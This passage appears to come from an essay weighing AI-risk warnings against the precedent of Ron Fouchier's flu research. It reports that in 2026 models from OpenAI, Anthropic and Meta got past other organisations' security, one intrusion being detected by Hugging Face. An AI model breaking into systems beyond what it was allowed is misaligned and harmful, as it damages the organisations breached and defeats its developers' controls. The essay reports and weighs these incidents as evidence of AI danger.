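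The flu researchers are the best precedent for a warning that also advertises the work, since Ron Fouchier's talk of danger made his research sound important. Outsiders could not test his virus on people, but they can check at least part of the danger from AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got past other organisations' security.

Those disclosures were closer to statements against interest than forecasts of extinction are, because they revealed failures in the companies' own controls. They don't show that a later model could kill everyone. But the evidence for the best-known case doesn't come only from OpenAI, since Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.
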